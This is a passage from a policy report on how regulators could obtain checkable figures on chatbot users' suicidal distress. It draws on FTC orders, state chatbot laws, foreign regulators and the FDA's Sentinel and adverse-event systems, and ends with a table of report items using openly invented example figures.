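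The FTC defines an assessment as any detection, measurement or analysis of how common or severe negative impacts are, and a negative impact as any actual or potential adverse effect related to the product. A company could argue that a count of users who were suicidal before they used its product is not an assessment of the product's effects. But the FTC also asks, in another question, which signals in minors' conversations trigger a review, and that would be hard to answer without describing how the company detects distress.

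The orders could fill some of the gaps in OpenAI's account. For example, if OpenAI measured distress before August 2025, the FTC could learn the rate. But the companies had to provide only information they already had, so a company that had never measured distress could truthfully answer that it had no figures. The FTC would at least learn whether a company had stayed silent because its results were bad or because it had none.

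The public has seen none of this, and no report from the inquiry is known as of late 2026. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that such studies often take years. Even a finished report may not show which company has the highest rate, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or without naming the company. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) describes a September 2026 investigation that also covers Anthropic, unlike the 2025 orders.

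### Other states and countries

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, but not to report how often they do so.

Many other states have since passed chatbot laws. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures in 2026, of which 16 became law. According to Legis1, a political news and data service, most of the state laws enacted so far take effect in 2027 or later. If several states require counts based on different definitions, it will not be possible to combine them into a total.

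Congress has been slower to act, and Stanford HAI, a university research institute, describes the pending federal bills as narrowly focused on protecting minors. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst who advises Congress, writes that much of what is known about people's interactions with these chatbots comes from short-term studies or the companies' own disclosures. She suggests that Congress could fund long-term research. Unlike counts of referrals, such studies could follow people after a conversation ends.

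The rules for medical products don't fill the gap either. Makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. But GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a federal overview from November 2026, notes that the FDA has not authorized any chatbot for mental health care. People use ChatGPT for emotional support, but OpenAI doesn't sell it as a medical device.

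Britain and Australia have relied on regulators' powers to demand information. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom can require transparency reports from the largest services. In 2024, Ofcom explained that the Act covers chatbots in certain cases, such as when they search several websites or let users share generated content. In October 2025, Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered four makers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children from harms such as encouragement of self-harm. Neither step required companies to publish how many users are in distress.

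### Two systems from medicine

Drug regulators also need to learn about rare harms from records too private to publish. The FDA uses two systems for this, and each would solve a different part of the same problem for chatbots.

#### Sentinel

Through the FDA's Sentinel System, hospitals and insurers answer the agency's queries without handing over patient records. The records share a common format, so the FDA can send every hospital and insurer the same program, for example to find out whether a drug causes bleeding. They run it on their own computers and return only summary tables, such as 40 cases of bleeding among 100,000 patients. Because the tables include the number of patients, the FDA can calculate rates and compare them.

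The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a similar system together. It would also like researchers to be able to follow an anonymized user across several conversations, compare users with and without features such as memory, and link chats to measures such as loneliness scores.

Such a system would be harder to run than Sentinel for two reasons. Medical records contain clinicians' diagnoses, while chats contain only text, so each company would have to run a classifier. The same classifier might also make more mistakes on one company's chats than on another's, because people write differently to a companion character than to a coding assistant, so clinicians would have to check a sample at each company.

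The other difference is that the hospitals and insurers in Sentinel didn't make the drug. An AI company would be testing its own product and could leave out inconvenient accounts without anyone noticing, so an auditor would need to confirm that the sample was complete.

#### Reports of side effects

The FDA also collects reports from doctors, patients and drug companies who suspect that a medicine caused harm. These *spontaneous reports* can reveal a problem that nobody thought to look for. Analysts check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

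The same method would work for chatbots. Suppose a regulator receives 400 complaints about one chatbot, 40 of which mention delusions, and 2,000 complaints about all the others, 50 of which mention delusions. Delusions would then appear in 10% of complaints about the first chatbot and 2.5% of complaints about the others. This fourfold difference would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't mean that the first chatbot's users are four times as likely to become delusional, because they might complain less about other things.

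The 40 complaints also cannot show how common such harm is, because most people who are harmed never file a report, some who do blame the wrong cause, and a single news story can prompt hundreds of reports. The Human Line Project's collection of almost 450 stories has the same limits.

Adam's Law will create two channels for such reports in California. From July 2027, chatbot companies must give parents, teachers and others a way to report incidents involving children. By 2028, the Attorney General must set up a public system for complaints about chatbots. If many families described teenagers who had stopped sleeping after long voice conversations, for instance, regulators would know what to look for, but they would need something like Sentinel to find out how common the problem was.

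### What a checkable report would contain

No single proposal covers everything readers would need to check a figure on distress, so the table combines items from several. Each item has an invented example for a company that estimates that 0.11% of its users express a suicide plan in a given week. Some of the sources propose the item for chatbots, while others already use or require something similar elsewhere.

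| Item | Invented example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | An explicit plan or intent to end one's own life, excluding fiction | McBain and colleagues |
| Unit | Users, following each one across conversations | Center for Humane Technology |
| Period | 1 to 7 March 2027, repeated every quarter | Steven Adler |
| Sample | 1 million random adult users, with all their messages from that week | Dobi and colleagues |
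| Error rates | The software detects 80% of cases, and 30% of its flags are wrong | Digital Services Act |
| Interval | 0.09% to 0.13% | Dobi and colleagues |
| Change log | A lower threshold since January (the old one would have given 0.10%) | EU rules on researchers' access to data |
| Outside replication | A university team found 0.12% with the same definition | Stanford University, Center for Humane Technology |

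Each of the three tiers that McBain and colleagues propose would still need an exact definition. Adler asked for regular reports but did not specify quarterly ones. Dobi and colleagues designed their sampling method and intervals for Pinterest, so both would need adapting to private chats. The EU's rules require companies to give approved researchers records of changes to their data, but not to publish those records.

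The Stanford University policy summary recommends that governments appoint independent evaluators and require reports on chatbots' test results and safety protocols. It doesn't specify a format for figures on distress. SB 243's annual report will include only one of the eight items, the period covered.

A company could publish the definition, unit, period and change log with almost no extra work, because it must already know them. To report the error rates and the interval, it would need clinicians to read a sample of private conversations. Outside replication is the most difficult, because outsiders would need conversations from a random sample of users, or a way to send queries to the company that holds those conversations.
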